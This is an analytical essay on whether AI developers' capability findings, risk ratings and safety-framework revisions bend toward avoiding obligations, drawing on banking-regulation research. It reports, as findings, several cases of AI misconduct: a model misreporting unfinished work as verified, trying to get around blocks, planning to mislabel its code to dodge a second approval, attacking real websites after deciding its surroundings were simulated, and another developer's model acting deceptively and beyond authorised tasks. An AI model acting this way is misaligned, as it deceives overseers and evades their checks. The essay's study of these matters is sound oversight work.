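Findings and ratings partly followed what depended on them. In 2026 Anthropic raised three of its four main risk ratings, and none of the increases obliged it to do anything. Over the same months it kept finding its models below the automated-research threshold, when finding them above it would have called for security work that Anthropic had not finished. A company trying to avoid new obligations might produce the same pattern. But Anthropic and OpenAI have also made findings that delayed releases or required expensive safeguards. And the evidence about Anthropic's newest models left so much room for judgment that an honest assessor could have reached the same conclusions.

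### Tests that could only rule a danger out

Anthropic used to test whether its models had reached the automated-research threshold by giving them a set of research tasks. A model that failed these tasks could hardly do a researcher's job, but one that passed might still be unable to, because the job includes a lot of work that no short task covers. The tasks were therefore useful only while models were still failing them.

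That stage ended quickly. In one task, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, lists the scores of successive models: Claude Opus 4 made the training 3 times as fast in May 2025, Opus 4.5 made it 16.5 times as fast that November, and Opus 4.6 made it 30 times as fast in February 2026. (Anthropic later discovered that it had run these tests on several types of processor. When it repeated them on one type, Opus 4 scored just below four times and the other two scores hardly changed.) Mythos 5 beat the top human mark on all but one of the tasks. Researchers call such a test saturated because they can no longer use it to measure how far a model is from the danger. Anthropic still reports the scores but no longer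 bases its finding on them.

A low score can also mean that the testers did not draw out the model's full abilities. Anthropic gave this explanation for its three-day overrun in 2024, writing that its staff had used the time to improve their methods for doing so. It also disclosed that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Better methods usually raise a model's score, so this reason does not look self-serving. But the longer interval that followed let the company go twice as long between findings, and a three-day overrun is a weak justification for three more months.

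### What sixteen employees thought

With the tasks saturated, Anthropic relied more on what its staff thought of the models. As METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the finding on Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low.

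People who use a model all day learn things about it that a test would miss. But these 16 employees worked for the company whose obligations depended on their answers, and they could interpret the question differently. One might imagine a model that does most of a junior colleague's tasks, and another might imagine one that needs no supervision for months.

When it released Opus 4.5, and again with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its assessments were too subjective. But it had little to gain from a convenient finding about Opus 4.6, because it had already promised sabotage reports that covered much of what the opposite finding would have required.

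Later that month, in its first risk report, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "far from being able to fully automate" research and development in key fields, and rated the risk very low. This is compatible with Anthropic's earlier doubts, which were about the work of one entry-level researcher. Anthropic had since dropped that lower level of the threshold, so the report considered the work of whole teams, which made the same model an easy case rather than a hard one.

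Another part of the policy still has something similar to the lower level, a threshold for models that could sabotage the work of an organisation that relies on them. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called this threshold "similar in spirit" to the one that Opus 4.6 had narrowly avoided, and said that several past models would meet it. It responded with a written risk assessment, which it had already promised to produce for such cases. So Anthropic readily accepted that its models were over a threshold when the main consequence was having to write such an assessment.

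### A convenient finding that was probably right

Mythos Preview was a much bigger advance than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic found it below the automated-research threshold "with less confidence than for any prior model". In June, Anthropic made the same finding about Mythos 5 because the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and AI had not doubled the pace of the company's progress.

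To support the first reason, Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5 by its staff and looked for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. In 41 cases the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't, and in 9 it tried to get around a block instead of stopping. In one of those nine, it planned to label its own code as a person's work so that the change would need one approval instead of two, but a permission check stopped it. Anthropic gave no comparable count for its human researchers, so we cannot tell from these figures alone how far the model is from replacing them.

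Anthropic based its second reason on an index that combines many tests into one score. Mythos Preview had jumped above the earlier trend, to about 159, and Mythos 5 scored about 161. Anthropic reasoned that if AI had begun to speed up its own development, Mythos 5 should have risen further above the trend, and it had not. The argument is sound in principle, but the margin of error on each score is larger than the gap between them, so the comparison could miss a modest acceleration. Anthropic also consulted internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research. It keeps most of them secret for competitive reasons.

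METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. It could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities, but thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate cutting-edge research projects that last several weeks. METR's judgment weakly supports Anthropic's finding.

In August Anthropic introduced CoBench, a test that gives outsiders something firmer to check. It measures how often a model can find the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved in their own work. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and a newer internal model, Model 2, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Because it published that figure in advance, readers will be able to tell if it later decides that 85% is not enough.

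The opposite finding would have come at an awkward time. Besides the outside review that its policy might then require, Anthropic has listed four pieces of work that it plans to complete by the time its models reach this threshold:

- ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers
- central records of all critical AI development, with AI checking them for threats
- systematic assessments of how its models behave
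- an internal team that finds more ways around its filters than the outsiders it pays to look for them

Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was not close to finishing all of this. In May, Anthropic had moved the target date for the first phase of the security research from 15 May to 30 September to concentrate on more general security improvements first. If Anthropic had found in the summer that a model was over the threshold, it would have been behind on its own plan. Because these plans are not conditions for using a model, the company would have faced embarrassment and more scrutiny but not an automatic pause.

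### Doubt about two kinds of weapons

In the June system card, Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos 5 had reached two weapons thresholds, and it resolved its doubts in opposite ways. The lower threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 had reached this threshold, and treated the model as if it had. Anthropic judged the model to be "near the border" of the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, but below it.

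Anthropic was much better prepared for the first finding than for the second. It had used filters against known weapons since Opus 4. It was still developing its protections against theft by a determined state, which matter more for novel weapons, and it thought such a state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's abilities without safeguards. We would expect this pattern if the readiness of safeguards influenced findings.

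The evidence was also different, though. Anthropic already treated earlier models as over the lower threshold because experts had found them capable enough, and Mythos 5 was better. The results on novel weapons were mixed. In the most worrying exercise, six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using AI. Their task was to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. After 16 hours, two of the three non-specialist teams had produced better plans than all the specialist teams. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

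Anthropic took this as a sign that the model might let ordinary biologists do the work of leading specialists, at least on some tasks. But only six teams took part. If specialists had no advantage, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five, so the result is consistent with no advantage, but two lucky teams could also have beaten specialists who were somewhat better. In other exercises, experts found that the model rarely produced original ideas and sometimes carried out plans after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic gave most weight to these weaknesses.

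Anthropic still restricted Fable 5. Its filters block advanced biological research, and only vetted users get the full abilities. The company also disclosed that the unprotected model can significantly help well-resourced attackers. In April it had conceded that many models already gave significant help "under a very literal reading" of the threshold's old wording, but it did not think the threshold was meant that way. Anthropic acted on much of the danger it disclosed, but did not make the finding that would have required those actions.

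### Findings that cost something

The clearest example of a finding against a developer's interest is still Anthropic's precautionary decision to release Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Anthropic accepted a lot of security work and filters that sometimes block legitimate users. It relaxed one part of the security standard first, but a company determined to avoid these measures could have tried to argue that the model was below the threshold.

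OpenAI has applied a similar burden of proof. It treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, and in February 2026 it announced that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity. Both times it called the decision a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Each decision required work on safeguards that OpenAI could have tried to avoid by demanding stronger proof.

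In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that OpenAI was slowing down Astra, its next major model, because the company could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity. The stakes were higher in this case because the Critical level restricts development as well as release.

The following month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. This safety judgment led OpenAI to give up a planned release, although it was not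 a finding that the model had reached a capability threshold. The setback was limited, because the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company made both decisions soon afterwards. Another incident could have brought lawsuits and tighter regulation, so caution was partly in OpenAI's interest. Banks with too little capital rarely have such a strong reason to report more risk. The earlier decisions on Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent are better evidence of restraint because neither company had just had a comparable failure.

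Google DeepMind has more often stopped just short of finding that a model reached a threshold. Its early-warning levels call for closer attention before a model reaches a critical capability level. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the early-warning level for weapons. The company's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro later placed that model above the early-warning level for cybersecurity but below every critical capability level. An early warning lets a company acknowledge doubt without taking on all the obligations of a full finding. That can be sensible, but it also means these findings don't show how Google DeepMind would behave if a finding had serious consequences for the company.

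### Every rating from February to August

Unlike a capability finding, a risk rating takes safeguards into account. Anthropic has rated the risk of misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developers' intentions, for longer than the others. In October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed Anthropic's models from that summer as practice for obligations not yet in force, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave almost the same rating in its February 2026 sabotage report on Opus 4.6, as NDTV reported in *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

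From then on, the company rated four kinds of catastrophic risk.

| 2026 | Misalignment | Automated research | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, risk report | Very low but not negligible | Very low | Very low but not negligible | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| April, Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Less confidence than before, no separate rating | Very low but not negligible | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
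| June, Mythos 5 | Very low (the summary gave "low" until 25 June) | No separate rating | Low but not negligible | Low, but higher than for any previous model |
| August, risk report | Low | Low, with less confidence | Low, and February's rating corrected to low | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic does not define these words precisely. In February it rated three of the four risks "very low" and then summed up all four as "low". Mowshowitz thinks that without strict definitions, the choice between the labels is partly a matter of impression. A one-step change in a rating could therefore reflect a real change in the company's view or just a different writer.

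The qualifications attached to a risk rating are sometimes more informative than the rating itself. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview kept the rating at "very low" but reported errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic did not think these errors were dangerous in a model of that ability, but warned that the same standard of care would be inadequate for more capable models.

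Anthropic's June correction to the Mythos 5 system card almost certainly fixed a drafting error, and nothing depended on it. The summary published on 9 June described misalignment risk as low, and on 25 June Anthropic changed this to "very low". Comparing only the two summaries would suggest that the company lowered its risk rating after release, but the card's detailed section had given the lower rating throughout. Anthropic had also rated the risk "very low" for Opus 4.8 in May, and the original summary said the assessment "remains" the same, which would have been wrong if the rating had just gone up.

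In the same card, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "low", one step higher than in April, a change that attracted less attention. It did not explain the increase, and described its conclusions as very similar to those in February.

### Why the ratings went up in August

A likely reason for the weapons rating emerged two months later. The filters that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4 had never covered the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with models on these platforms without the filters. A setting meant for internal use had stopped the filters from blocking or logging suspicious requests. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even an amateur looking for help with a weapon.

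Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything that people had written during those 11 months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clear misuse. The company thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased the danger in practice, but that finding it made it more likely that other gaps remained undiscovered. It therefore corrected February's rating for weapons from "very low" to "low".

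Anthropic made this correction honestly. It described the new fact, explained how it had assessed the damage, and changed an old rating that it could have left alone. The gap also limits what we can infer from the decision on Opus 4. In May 2025 the company accepted a burdensome finding that brought new protections, but for almost a year it did not notice that those protections left out tens of thousands of people.

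The misalignment rating, by contrast, rose because Anthropic's models had reached the open internet and attacked real websites during tests of their hacking abilities. A letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar notes that the first incident was in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one case Mythos 5 correctly recognised that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but then persuaded itself that they were simulated. When Anthropic confirmed in June that misalignment risk was "very low", at least one of these incidents had already happened without its knowledge.

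Anthropic wrote in August that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, and that it had chosen "low" because it was less certain. It had asked a copy of Mythos 5 to compare the draft report with internal messages and documents. According to that review, which Anthropic published, senior staff had argued both for and against raising the rating. The reviewer was Anthropic's own product, but the review is still unusual in showing internal disagreement over a rating.

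Mowshowitz thinks the lower rating was never defensible. Anthropic's total risk included the risk that someone deliberately trains a model to misbehave, and Anthropic rated that part alone as low, so the total had to be at least low. He would be inclined to call the overall risk medium, and he found some of the company's arguments weaker than he had expected. If he is right, the August increase only raised the rating to the minimum consistent with Anthropic's own reasoning.

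The third increase got little attention. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" in February and "low" in August. SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) that the company had become less confident that its models were below the threshold, because its best tests could no longer adequately measure their capabilities.

None of these increases triggered a required safeguard. Under Anthropic's policy, a "low" rating carries no more penalty than a "very low" one, and Axios reported that the company was not broadly slowing its development. Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, but its staff were already using it heavily.

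### Do the cases fit the banking pattern?

If developers behaved like banks short of capital, we would expect them to raise their estimates when nothing depended on the answer and keep them low when a higher estimate would burden them. The table compares the main cases with this prediction. "Up" means the developer judged a model more dangerous, or its risk higher, than before.

| Date | Judgment | Direction | What a higher estimate would require | Fits? |
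|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic treats Opus 4 as needing ASL-3 | Up | New filters and security controls | No |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT Agent as High in biology | Up | Safeguards before release | No |
| February 2026 | Anthropic finds Opus 4.6 below the automated-research threshold | Unchanged | A written argument, much of it already promised | Weakly |
| June 2026 | Anthropic finds Mythos 5 below the novel-weapons threshold | Unchanged | Wider filters, which Anthropic largely added anyway | Weakly |
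| June 2026 | Anthropic corrects its summary of misalignment risk | Down | Nothing | No |
| August 2026 | Anthropic raises its misalignment rating | Up | Nothing | Yes |
| August 2026 | Anthropic corrects February's weapons rating | Up | Nothing | Yes |
| August 2026 | Anthropic finds its models below the automated-research threshold | Unchanged | Possible outside review, unfinished security work | Yes |
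| August to September 2026 | OpenAI slows Astra and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Up | Delayed releases | No |

The cases that fit the pattern are all from Anthropic in 2026, after it rewrote its policy. The two clearest exceptions are from 2025, and in at least one of them work on safeguards began long before the finding. Anthropic was already building its ASL-3 protections in October 2024, seven months before it released Opus 4. So its decision might also reflect this preparation, because a finding is easier to accept when much of the work is done. But companies start such work because they expect to need it, and Anthropic would have had less reason to prepare if it had intended to conclude that the model was below the threshold.

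When Anthropic became less confident in its assessment of automated research, it raised its risk rating, which required nothing of it, but did not change its capability finding. This could be reasonable. If Anthropic had thought the chance that its best model was over the threshold was 2% in February and 10% in August, it should have raised the rating and still concluded that the model was probably below the threshold.

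But under the 2025 policy's burden of proof, doubt alone could have changed the finding, as it did for Opus 4. The company said in April that its new system cards would focus less on whether a test can rule a threshold in or out and more on the overall level of risk. Growing uncertainty can now lead to a higher rating without triggering any new requirement, whereas previously it would have made a required safeguard more likely.

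## What can the timing of a revision prove?

The date of a revision can be a good reason to look into it, but it can't show why the developer made it. A company that wants to escape a rule will rewrite it before it applies, but an honest company may do the same when it first tries the rule on a real model and discovers that the wording doesn't work. To tell these cases apart, we need to know whether the revision loosened or tightened the rule, how large the change was, how much notice the developer gave and whether later events supported it.

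### The argument from timing

The case for suspicion usually goes something like this:

1. Developers tend to revise their rules and findings shortly before a commitment would take effect.
2. Most of these revisions are loosenings.
3. Developers who were simply learning from experience would not produce this pattern.
4. So the wish to avoid a constraint influenced the revisions.

At least three of the eight revisions that Anthropic lists since October 2024 took effect in the two weeks before it released a model, and OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework the day before it released o3. But these examples are not a fair sample, because critics read a policy most closely when a major model comes out and may never notice a loosening at other times.

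The best figures on the direction of revisions come from *Silent Revision* (2026), in which Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers and traced what happened to each commitment. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved somewhere less prominent or less binding. That percentage leaves out the 173 new commitments that the frameworks gained. If we count every new commitment as a tightening, loosenings make up only 48% of the changes. Neither figure accounts for importance. Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause and Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six each count as one weakening.

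The 75% also leaves out some of the most suspicious cases. Zhu did not trace Anthropic's revisions of May 2025, May 2026 or July 2026, because the company had already published marked-up copies showing every edit. Zhu also did not compare the timing of revisions with release dates. If three-quarters of changes loosen a framework regardless of when they are made, then six loosenings among eight revisions just before releases would not be unusual.

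The claim that honest learning would look different has some force. If a threshold is a developer's best guess at where the danger begins, it should turn out too strict about as often as too lax. A developer that keeps correcting its guess in the same direction should have anticipated the next correction. But a threshold is also a rule, and a careful developer may deliberately make it too strict and plan to relax it later, in which case honest corrections would mostly loosen it.

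### Why honest corrections would cluster too

The best innocent explanation for the timing is that developers examine their thresholds closely only when a model gets near them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve developers' frameworks on how well they put numbers on their thresholds, and eight scored 10% or less. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help is meaningful.

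A phrase like this causes no trouble while models are weak, because help from a model that can't plan a simple experiment isn't meaningful on any reading. But if a later model saves a trained biologist two weeks of work, staff have to decide whether that is meaningful, and they discover that the policy doesn't specify. Anthropic gave this kind of account when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It said it had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and in some cases could tell that a model had approached a threshold but not whether the model had passed it.

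Anthropic promised to reconsider its thresholds whenever it strengthened its safeguards, so we would expect some revisions to cluster around those changes. A revision at that point could simply mean that the company kept its promise.

This explains when a developer clarifies a vague word better than it explains whether the developer chooses a strict or a lenient meaning. It also doesn't cover rules that were already clear, such as Anthropic's abandoned promise to define its ASL-4 tests in advance. And people can sometimes find ambiguities without a new model, as readers did with Anthropic's February 2026 threshold for automated research. Developers could find more of these problems early by asking outsiders to apply a draft threshold to several hypothetical models.

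### Eight revisions and a calendar

To judge how surprising a cluster of revisions is, we can compare it with what we would expect if the dates were random. Suppose a developer makes eight revisions and four major releases in a year, and six of the revisions fall within the 14 days before a release. The releases are well spread out, so the 14-day windows cover 56 days, or about 15% of the year. If revisions fell on random days, we would expect one or two of the eight to land in a window.

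The binomial formula gives the chance that six or more of the eight revisions land in the windows. The chance that six particular revisions do and the other two don't is 0.153⁶ × 0.847², or about 0.0009%. There are 28 ways to choose the six, so the chance of exactly six is about 0.026%. We then add the much smaller chances of seven and eight.

If the developer had twelve releases instead, the windows would cover 168 days, or 46% of the year, and the same cluster would be much less remarkable.

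| Revisions inside the windows | Ways to choose them | Chance with 4 releases | Chance with 12 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28 | 0.026% | 7.8% |
| 7 | 8 | 0.001% | 1.9% |
| 8 | 1 | Under 0.0001% | 0.2% |
| 6 or more | | About 0.03% | About 10% |

The calculation assumes that every day is equally likely and that the revision dates are independent of each other. The second assumption is often false, because companies publish several changes at once. Suppose the eight revisions came in three documents, and the two documents published inside the windows contained six of them. We then have three dates rather than eight. With four releases, the chance that at least two of three random dates land in the windows is about 6%, roughly 200 times the chance calculated for eight independent dates.

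Choosing the window before looking at the dates also matters. Suppose only four of the eight revisions had fallen within 14 days of one of the four releases, which would happen by chance 2.3% of the time. An analyst who also tried windows of 7, 21, 30 and 60 days, and reported the most striking result, would have had five opportunities to find something this unlikely. The probability of finding at least one such result could be as high as 12%.

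The 0.03% is very strong evidence against random dates, but it is not the probability that the developer is honest, because closer scrutiny before releases would also make revisions cluster. Suppose that a developer trying to escape its rules would make 80% of its revisions just before releases, and an honest developer 60%. The first would make exactly six of eight revisions then 29% of the time, and the second 21% of the time. If we began by thinking the two explanations equally likely, we should now put the chance that the developer was trying to escape its rules at 58%, so the cluster would be very weak evidence of a bad motive.

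### Better evidence than the date

Other features of a revision do more to separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | If the developer wanted to avoid a constraint | If closer scrutiny exposed a faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Revisions cluster before triggers | Revisions cluster before triggers |
| Direction | Loosenings are more common near triggers than at other times | The mix is about the same near triggers as at other times |
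| Size | Just enough for the pending model to pass, and larger where the constraint is expensive | Enough to fix the fault, whether or not the pending model passes |
| Prior notice | The new wording appears late, after the developer has seen the test results | The developer reports the problem when it finds it, and may still apply the old wording to the pending model |
| Later evidence | The danger often turns out to be one that the old rule covered | The new rule holds up, even when a stricter reading would cost nothing |

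Whether a revision loosens or tightens the rules is useful evidence only with a comparison. Anthropic also tightened its rules when models were close to thresholds. For example, it added a threshold for state weapons programmes seven weeks before it released Opus 4. A developer could add several easy promises while removing a difficult one, so difficult tightenings count for more than easy ones. One difficult tightening is the pause in general releases that Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

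Studies of banks show why it matters how much a developer gains from a revision. Begley and colleagues found that the link between low equity and underestimated trading risk was stronger at banks where trading was a larger part of the business, and after a bank's shares had done badly, when raising new capital is harder. Behn and colleagues likewise found more underreporting at banks that gained more from it. By this standard, Anthropic's new definition of novel weapons in May 2026 looks less suspicious than its date suggests, since the old one would have required little of the company. The removal of the commitment to pause looks more suspicious, because keeping it might have stopped development for years. This test is imperfect, since an honest company would also look most closely at the rules that could burden it the most.

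Announcing a rule change in advance makes it harder to fit the rule to a result. A developer that has found a real fault in a rule can announce the new wording for future models and judge the pending one by the old wording. This causes little difficulty if the model passes under both. If it fails only under the old wording, the developer has to accept a delay it considers pointless or explain publicly why it won't. Anthropic partly did this for Opus 4.8 by comparing the old and new definitions side by side.

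Evidence that emerges after a revision takes longer to arrive, but it has already complicated one case. In July 2026 Anthropic made its automated-research threshold harder to reach, and in August it found that its models were below it. On 10 November it disclosed in an amended prospectus, a document for prospective investors, that it had now met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

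If Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid this finding, it gained at most four months, but those months may have mattered. The public version of the August report put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of two. METR, which had read the unredacted version, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the revision, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic was therefore probably very close to the threshold when it made the revision, which outsiders could not tell at the time. The November finding is evidence that Anthropic was willing to admit publicly that it had crossed the threshold. However, investors can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of its prospectus, so by then Anthropic also had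 a new reason to be candid.

### What banking had that AI lacks

Economists had four tools for detecting low risk estimates at banks, and each works less well for AI developers.

Several banks often rate the same borrower, and sometimes a public body does too. *Corporate loans, banks’ internal risk estimates and central bank collateral* (Calza, Hey and colleagues) compares banks' ratings of company loans with ratings that central banks produced themselves. Each AI developer, however, makes capability findings only about its own models, using its own definitions. Outside reviewers such as METR come closest to a second opinion, but they rely heavily on evidence from the developer.

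AI developers publish nothing like a bank's quarterly capital figures, so outsiders can't rank them by how much they need relief from their safety commitments. Researchers can use an approaching release as a proxy for that need, but not every release creates pressure. The release of Opus 4.8, for example, put little pressure on Anthropic because the company had already cleared a more capable model.

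Banking rules changed the reward for a low estimate at times the banks did not fully control, whereas AI developers choose when to test, release and revise. When Anthropic changed its automated-research threshold in July, it also allowed its risk reports to describe the situation on a chosen date instead of the day of publication. It wanted to avoid rushed analysis of very recent changes, which is reasonable, but this lets the company pick the cut-off date as well as the rule. Reviews required by law would be more useful to researchers. Zhu notes that the European Union's code of practice requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least once a year, and researchers could compare changes made at these reviews with changes made just before releases.

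The record of actual defaults is the hardest tool to replace. If a developer put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% when it was really 1%, ten years without a catastrophe would still be 90% likely, compared with 99% if the estimate were right. A decade without one would therefore provide almost no evidence about which figure was correct. A bank with thousands of borrowers would discover an error that large within a year. Researchers can look at near misses, security failures and later test results instead, but none of these gives a rate to compare with a rating such as "low".

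There are also far fewer cases among AI developers than among banks. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, followed 115 banks in 21 countries before and after supervisors approved their models. Zhu found twelve AI developers with published frameworks, seven of which had revised theirs, for a total of 19 revisions. Eight of those were Anthropic's, so a statistical study of all 19 would largely be a study of one company.

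Finally, economists could track the banks' estimates under a rule that the banks could not rewrite. AI developers can change their own thresholds, so someone who compared only a developer's findings from year to year might read "below the threshold" each time and not notice that the threshold had moved.

### Three ways to reach a convenient answer

Incentives can influence a revision through deliberate gaming or motivated reasoning. In deliberate gaming, managers change a rule because they know it would stop them, then give a different reason in public. In motivated reasoning, nobody lies, because people sincerely come to believe what suits them. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can find a justification that seems reasonable to them. Vague thresholds and ambiguous tests make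 such a justification easy to find.

Choosing among defensible methods can also produce a convenient answer. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated experiments with no real effect and let the researcher make four ordinary choices after seeing the data, such as which of two outcomes to report and whether to collect more observations. The chance of a false positive rose from 5% to 61%. An AI developer has similar choices about which tests to run, how to combine them and which score counts as a warning.

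Suppose a developer raises the score that triggers a warning from 70 to 80 after a model scores 74. The managers may know that 70 was right, or they may have convinced themselves that it was always too low. Or three analysts may have proposed 70, 75 and 80 in good faith, and the company may have chosen the number that caused it the least trouble. In each case, outsiders see the same new number and date, and perhaps the same respectable explanation. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need to know who had seen the result, which alternatives the company had considered and what people wrote to each other at the time.

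Companies' descriptions of their revisions don't settle the question either. Zhu found that developers failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings in their own accounts, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu does not infer an intent to conceal, because the people who write the accounts may just be keen to describe what they added. The difference also nearly disappears, to 33% against 30%, if a vague mention of the change counts.

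Bank supervisors act on warning signs without waiting for proof of intent. A perfectly accurate trading model will produce five or more exceptions in a 250-day year about 11% of the time. The fifth exception still obliges the bank to defend its model, because asking an honest bank for evidence does much less harm than missing a dishonest or careless one. If an AI developer loosens a rule two weeks before a release, it could reasonably be required, without any accusation of cheating, to show what it knew and why the change could not wait.

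### A test fixed in advance

Researchers could test for suspicious timing more fairly by writing down their method before collecting the data. Zhu's study is a useful model for classifying the changes because it defines what counts as a material change, publishes its rules and reports how often repeated classifications agreed. A new test should improve on its choice of coders, though. No human other than Zhu classified the changes independently, and the additional coders were all versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies in the study.

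A test of timing might fix these choices:

| Choice | Rule to set in advance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions | Count only those published after the test is announced, and count each document once | Past revisions suggested the hypothesis, and changes published together are not independent |
| Direction | Two people who don't know the dates classify the overall effect as loosening, tightening or unclear | Knowing that a release was close could influence them |
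| Trigger | The first release of a model more capable than the developer's previous best, including a release to selected customers | Otherwise an analyst could decide afterwards whether a case like Mythos Preview counts |
| Window | The 14 days before the release, and the day itself | A fixed length prevents a search for the most striking one |
| Comparison | All other days at the same developer | Some developers revise their policies much more often than others |
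| Prediction | Loosenings make up a larger share of revisions inside the windows than outside | Closer scrutiny alone would make both loosenings and tightenings more common there |

Zhu classifies a change that is partly stricter and partly looser as a weakening. For this test, it would be better to classify such changes as unclear and publish the result with and without them. Researchers should also record how expensive each constraint would have been, to check whether the more expensive ones were loosened more.

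A test like this would take years. Suppose the true share of loosenings was 80% among revisions near releases and 50% at other times. Researchers would need about 40 revisions in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Zhu's list contains ten revisions, from six developers, for the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, collecting 80 would take almost five years, and longer if most fell outside the windows.

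A developer that knew about the window could avoid it by publishing a loosening 15 days before a release instead of two. The count would then miss the change, but outsiders would at least have two weeks to object before the model came out.

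## What would developers have to disclose?

A developer that revises its safety framework would have to disclose what it knew about its models when it proposed the change, how ready its safeguards were, and whether the change altered its finding about any model. Banks in the European Union already give their supervisors similar information when they change a risk model. California requires large AI developers to publish a justification for material changes, but not the facts needed to check it.

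### Seven facts about a revision

A typical changelog gives the new wording, the date it took effect and a short reason. These can look the same for a self-serving revision and an honest correction, so a reader would need more information to tell the two apart.

| What the developer would disclose | What it could help rule out |
|---|---|
| Every past version, with dates and marked-up changes | That the developer loosened a rule without announcing it, or that critics noticed only the loosenings |
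| The date someone proposed the change, and the date the company adopted it | That the developer wrote the new rule to fit a test result, if the proposal is older than the result |
| The date of the first evidence that a model was near the threshold | That the developer did not know the change might matter, if the evidence is older than the proposal |
| The state of the required safeguards on that date | That the developer wanted to avoid a delay, if the safeguards were ready |
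| The finding under both the old and the new wording | That the change let a model through, if the findings are the same |
| Changes to tests and warning scores | That the developer got a convenient finding by changing the test instead of the rule, if it changed no tests |
| Objections from staff, and the company's reply | That nobody at the company had noticed a problem, if staff had pointed it out in writing |

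If a developer proposed a change in November and first saw a worrying result in March, it did not write the new rule to fit that result. It might still have wanted to avoid a constraint it expected. Anthropic's leaders, for example, expected before the February 2026 rewrite that the old rules could soon bind.

The date of the first evidence needs a strict definition, because otherwise a company could claim it knew nothing until its final report. It could be the first day a model's test score passed the warning level, or the first day someone responsible for the assessment wrote that the company might not be able to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Disclosing that date and the state of Anthropic's security at the time would have answered most of Greenblatt's questions about Opus 4.

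A developer would have to disclose the state of its safeguards, its closest equivalent to a bank's capital ratio. It would list each safeguard that a risk finding would require and estimate how long that safeguard would take to finish.

The developer would apply the old and new wording to the same model and the same evidence. The people who wanted the change would usually make both judgments, and they might decide that the model was below the old threshold too. But they would have to publish that judgment, and later evidence could prove them wrong.

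Objections are harder to interpret. People at any large company disagree, so an objection alone doesn't mean much, and a lack of objections may only mean that few people saw the draft. It matters more whether someone warned of a specific problem and whether the company had an answer.

### A sample entry

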